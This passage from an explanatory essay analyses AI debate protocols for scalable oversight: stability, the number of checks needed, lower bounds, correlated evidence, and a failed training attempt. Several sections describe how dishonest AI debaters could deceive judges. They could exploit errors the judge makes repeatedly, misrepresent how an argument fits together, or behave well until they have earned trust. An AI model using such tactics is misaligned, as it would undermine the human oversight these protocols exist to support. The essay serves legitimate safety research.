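Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ρ equals the one in their definition of stability. If 66 papers really support the assumption, an estimator that contradicts it must be wrong by at least 26 percentage points about at least one paper, and an honest prover can easily punish an error that large.

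### How many checks it takes

The judge may be unable to check even a single paper, so the defender splits that subclaim again. If there are d rounds and ρ is the same in each, the attacker has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of reaching a false statement. Checking the full argument would require examining q^d statements, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With three rounds, 99 subclaims per split and ρ equal to 4, the full argument has 970,299 final statements, but one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false one.

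A single debate therefore gives only a weak incentive to be honest, because an honest defender always wins but a liar may still win 63 times out of 64. Li and colleagues solve this by repeating the debate. If the defender has to win about 190 debates in a row on the same claim, a liar will lose at least one of them 95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the judge never misjudges the final statement. If the judge is wrong 4% of the time, an honest defender will almost certainly lose at least one of the 190 debates. The designer would instead have to compare loss rates, which are about 4% for an honest defender and at least 5.4% for a liar. Telling the two apart with 95% reliability takes more than 2,000 debates, even if the judge's mistakes are independent.

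The newer protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, not just on average. The attacker also has a fixed best strategy that works whatever the defender does, while a good estimator has to adjust to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, but their paper is purely theoretical.

### Why long proofs gain nothing

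Since one wrong step overturns a conjunctive argument, each step must have a weight of at least 1. With q steps, the total weight is q, so ρ = q and ρ^d = q^d. For these arguments, the protocol saves nothing compared with checking every step.

The defender can't avoid this by making smaller splits. Suppose the judge allows any split with ρ up to 4. A defender with a proof of 1,024 steps can divide it in half, then divide one half again, and continue for ten rounds. Each split has a ρ of 2, so the judge allows it. But the chance of ending on the one false step is 1 in 1,024, the same as if the attacker had chosen a step at random. Finding that step with 95% probability would take about 3,000 debates, which is more work than reading the whole proof. A designer has to limit ρ^d for the whole argument as well as ρ for each split.

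Adding a second proof doesn't help either. If two proofs of 1,000 steps each support the same false conclusion, each contains at least one wrong step. There could be only two wrong steps in 2,000, so checking a random step would still find an error only once in 1,000 tries on average.

A judge who rejects fragile arguments will therefore reject long proofs, as will a judge who goes by the base rate. In mathematics, a debater can sometimes avoid rejection under either rule by providing a machine-checked proof.

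### Whether another protocol could do better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on the number of questions. Suppose a checker has the whole tree of subclaims, the help of an honest attacker and unlimited conversation with the defender, but can ask the human judge only m questions. For any true claim whose splits all have a ρ of at least some value, some of the judge's answers can be changed so that the claim becomes false but the checker's chance of accepting it changes by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 95% of the time both before and after the change, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. In the example where ρ^d is 64, that is 58 questions under any set of rules.

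The proof assumes that human judgment is a *black box*. The checker can ask the judge questions and see the answers, but has no information about how the judge reaches them. The proof also assumes that the final questions are all different. If the question were the same at all thousand steps of an argument, one answer would settle every step.

A mathematician reading a proof often notices a suspicious lemma and checks it first, rather than treating the proof as a black box. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use what the attacker already knows in this way. They find it implausible that anyone could examine human judgment as fully as complexity theorists examine a computer program, by reading its code.

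### Robust arguments without an opponent

The same idea works without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where every passage needs a human judgment. It calls a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of those judgments change. A liar must then misreport more than that fraction to change the result, so random spot checks are likely to find a false judgment. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the judgments, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a liar. Spot checks don't give this assurance when the result depends on every judgment.

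Chen and colleagues also argue that a conclusion that depends on every human judgment isn't very meaningful, because people make mistakes. This is another reason to prefer stable arguments. A judge who misjudges 4% of steps will usually find fault with at least one step of a correct 60-step physics argument. In the example with 66 supporting papers, the same judge would make about three mistakes, but it would take 17 to change the result.

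Checking a robust computation can take very little work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) restores the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that its answer can't depend on what the checker has already asked. In tests on computations that called a small image classifier up to 67 million times, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. But the tests used computations that were already robust, and the method requires the whole computation to be written down in advance, which is rarely possible for an argument in ordinary language.

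### How many honest arguments are stable

Barnes praised the 2025 protocol as technical work but called its stability condition "pretty strong". As she read it, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That excludes any argument where errors can accumulate. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had given in 2020 or gave much reason to worry less about obfuscation.

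The 2026 papers partly answer Barnes's objection. They allow errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and they state the resources this requires. Barnes had written that what matters is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is lying while exploring the argument, and ρ^d measures that. But the lower bound also supports her objection, because it shows that every protocol of this type needs a lot of resources to handle the conjunctive arguments she was worried about.

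Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for each true answer, and training would reward the prover for finding it. But some subjects may have no stable arguments. Jacob Pfau suggested having debaters argue about which theorems a textbook uses in a proof, but he thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

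The 2025 version of the paper included a theorem about how to make arguments stable. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment, the prover can replace the judgment with a majority vote over the evidence. This works when the estimator's errors are roughly independent, as the original definition of stability required, but it doesn't make a conjunctive argument stable under the corrected definition.

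Suppose 99 pieces of evidence support each step of a thousand-step proof. A liar needs only one false step, so they have to misdescribe only 50 of the 99,000 pieces. A random check finds one of those about once in 2,000 tries, which is worse than checking the steps themselves. The extra evidence makes the judge's opinion of each step more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on every step.

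### Evidence that is wrong all at once

Majority votes can also fail when the evidence shares a flaw, as when 66 papers support a claim but all use the same faulty measurements. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a note posted online in 2026, calculates how much this weakens the 2025 theorem. Its author says that nobody who works on debate protocols had checked it, but the main calculations are simple and correct.

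Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 99 pieces will almost never be wrong. Now suppose all the pieces share a blind spot that makes them all wrong at once 5% of the time. Each piece is as reliable as before, so checking them individually doesn't reveal the blind spot. But the majority is now wrong 5% of the time, however many pieces the debater adds.

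Even a slight correlation limits what more evidence can do. If c is the correlation between the errors, n pieces of evidence are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If pieces of evidence have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, even a billion of them count for no more than 100 independent pieces. Correlations are likely when one model, or several similar ones, supplies all the evidence.

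The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same debater and not relying on the majority when the correlation is too high. This would again require a track record, which the fragility test was supposed to make unnecessary, and a patient debater could behave well until it had a good record.

Judges can also make systematic errors. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter asked what happens if people always rate unpleasant claims as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of evaluating an enormous number of human judgments, so it can be safe only if working through all of those judgments would lead to a safe result. He called systematic human error a big issue and noted that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Random checks can't correct systematic errors, because the judge makes the same mistake on every statement of that type.

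### A failed attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. Small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, played both roles, and stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims. After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. They updated the prover after every fifth batch.

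Neither model learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models didn't clearly improve either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

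Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the protocol's incentives don't translate into something models can learn by standard training, or that this failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. They say that the models were small, the debates shallow and the verdicts noisy, and that they never tested obfuscated arguments. Their abstract describes provers that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but in their measurements the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed during training. A model that can't split a claim into relevant subclaims can't play this game, whatever the incentives. Guan and Hou also say that their results don't refute the protocol.

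In Google DeepMind's training run, a critic kept the judge reliable for longer, which suggests that more capable models can learn from debate. But Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable, and they think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. Their game also had no estimator and no test for fragility, so it provides little evidence about whether models could learn to give good probabilities for hundreds of subclaims.

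### Fragility compared with the base rate

| | Base-rate rejection | Rejection for fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Settled past arguments of the same kind, kept up to date | How the subclaims support the conclusion, and reliable verdicts on the final ones |
| When dishonest debaters adapt | They copy whatever form of argument the judge accepts | They must include many false subclaims or exploit errors that the judge makes repeatedly |
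| Honest arguments lost | Every unchecked argument in the rejected class | Those with no stable version, including most long proofs |

The fragility test works on questions unlike any in the past. But the judge has to know how the argument fits together, and a debater may misrepresent this. Suppose a debater says that a drug is safe because 66 of 99 trials found no harm, when all 66 relied on one laboratory to measure the dose. The conclusion then depends on a single claim that isn't on the list, that the laboratory measured the dose correctly. Li and colleagues let the judge reject any split that isn't obviously valid, but the judge, with the attacker's help, still has to notice what is missing.

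A test for fragility is much harder to cheat than a test for length, because a dishonest debater has to make many false statements to pass it, and each one gives the attacker another chance. The guarantee covers strategies nobody has seen before, so the designer doesn't have to keep measuring it as the debaters change. But the guarantee depends on the judge, and training will favour debaters who find the kinds of statement the judge reliably gets wrong.

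Unlike base-rate rejection, the fragility test also gives the debater a reason to prefer correct arguments to wrong ones within the same class, because a stable correct argument wins and a stable wrong one sometimes loses.

Nobody has measured how many honest arguments each rule would reject. In the earlier example, 40 honest arguments had to be long. If 25 of them had stable versions, a judge who tested for fragility would reject only the other 15. Testing for fragility could keep many more honest arguments in medicine or social science, where conclusions often rest on many studies, but almost no more in mathematics.

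Some honest arguments would fail even though they are stable. In the translation example, the conclusion that a phrase is sarcastic would survive even if thousands of the supporting sentences were misleading, but a judge who can't read the language can't check any of them.
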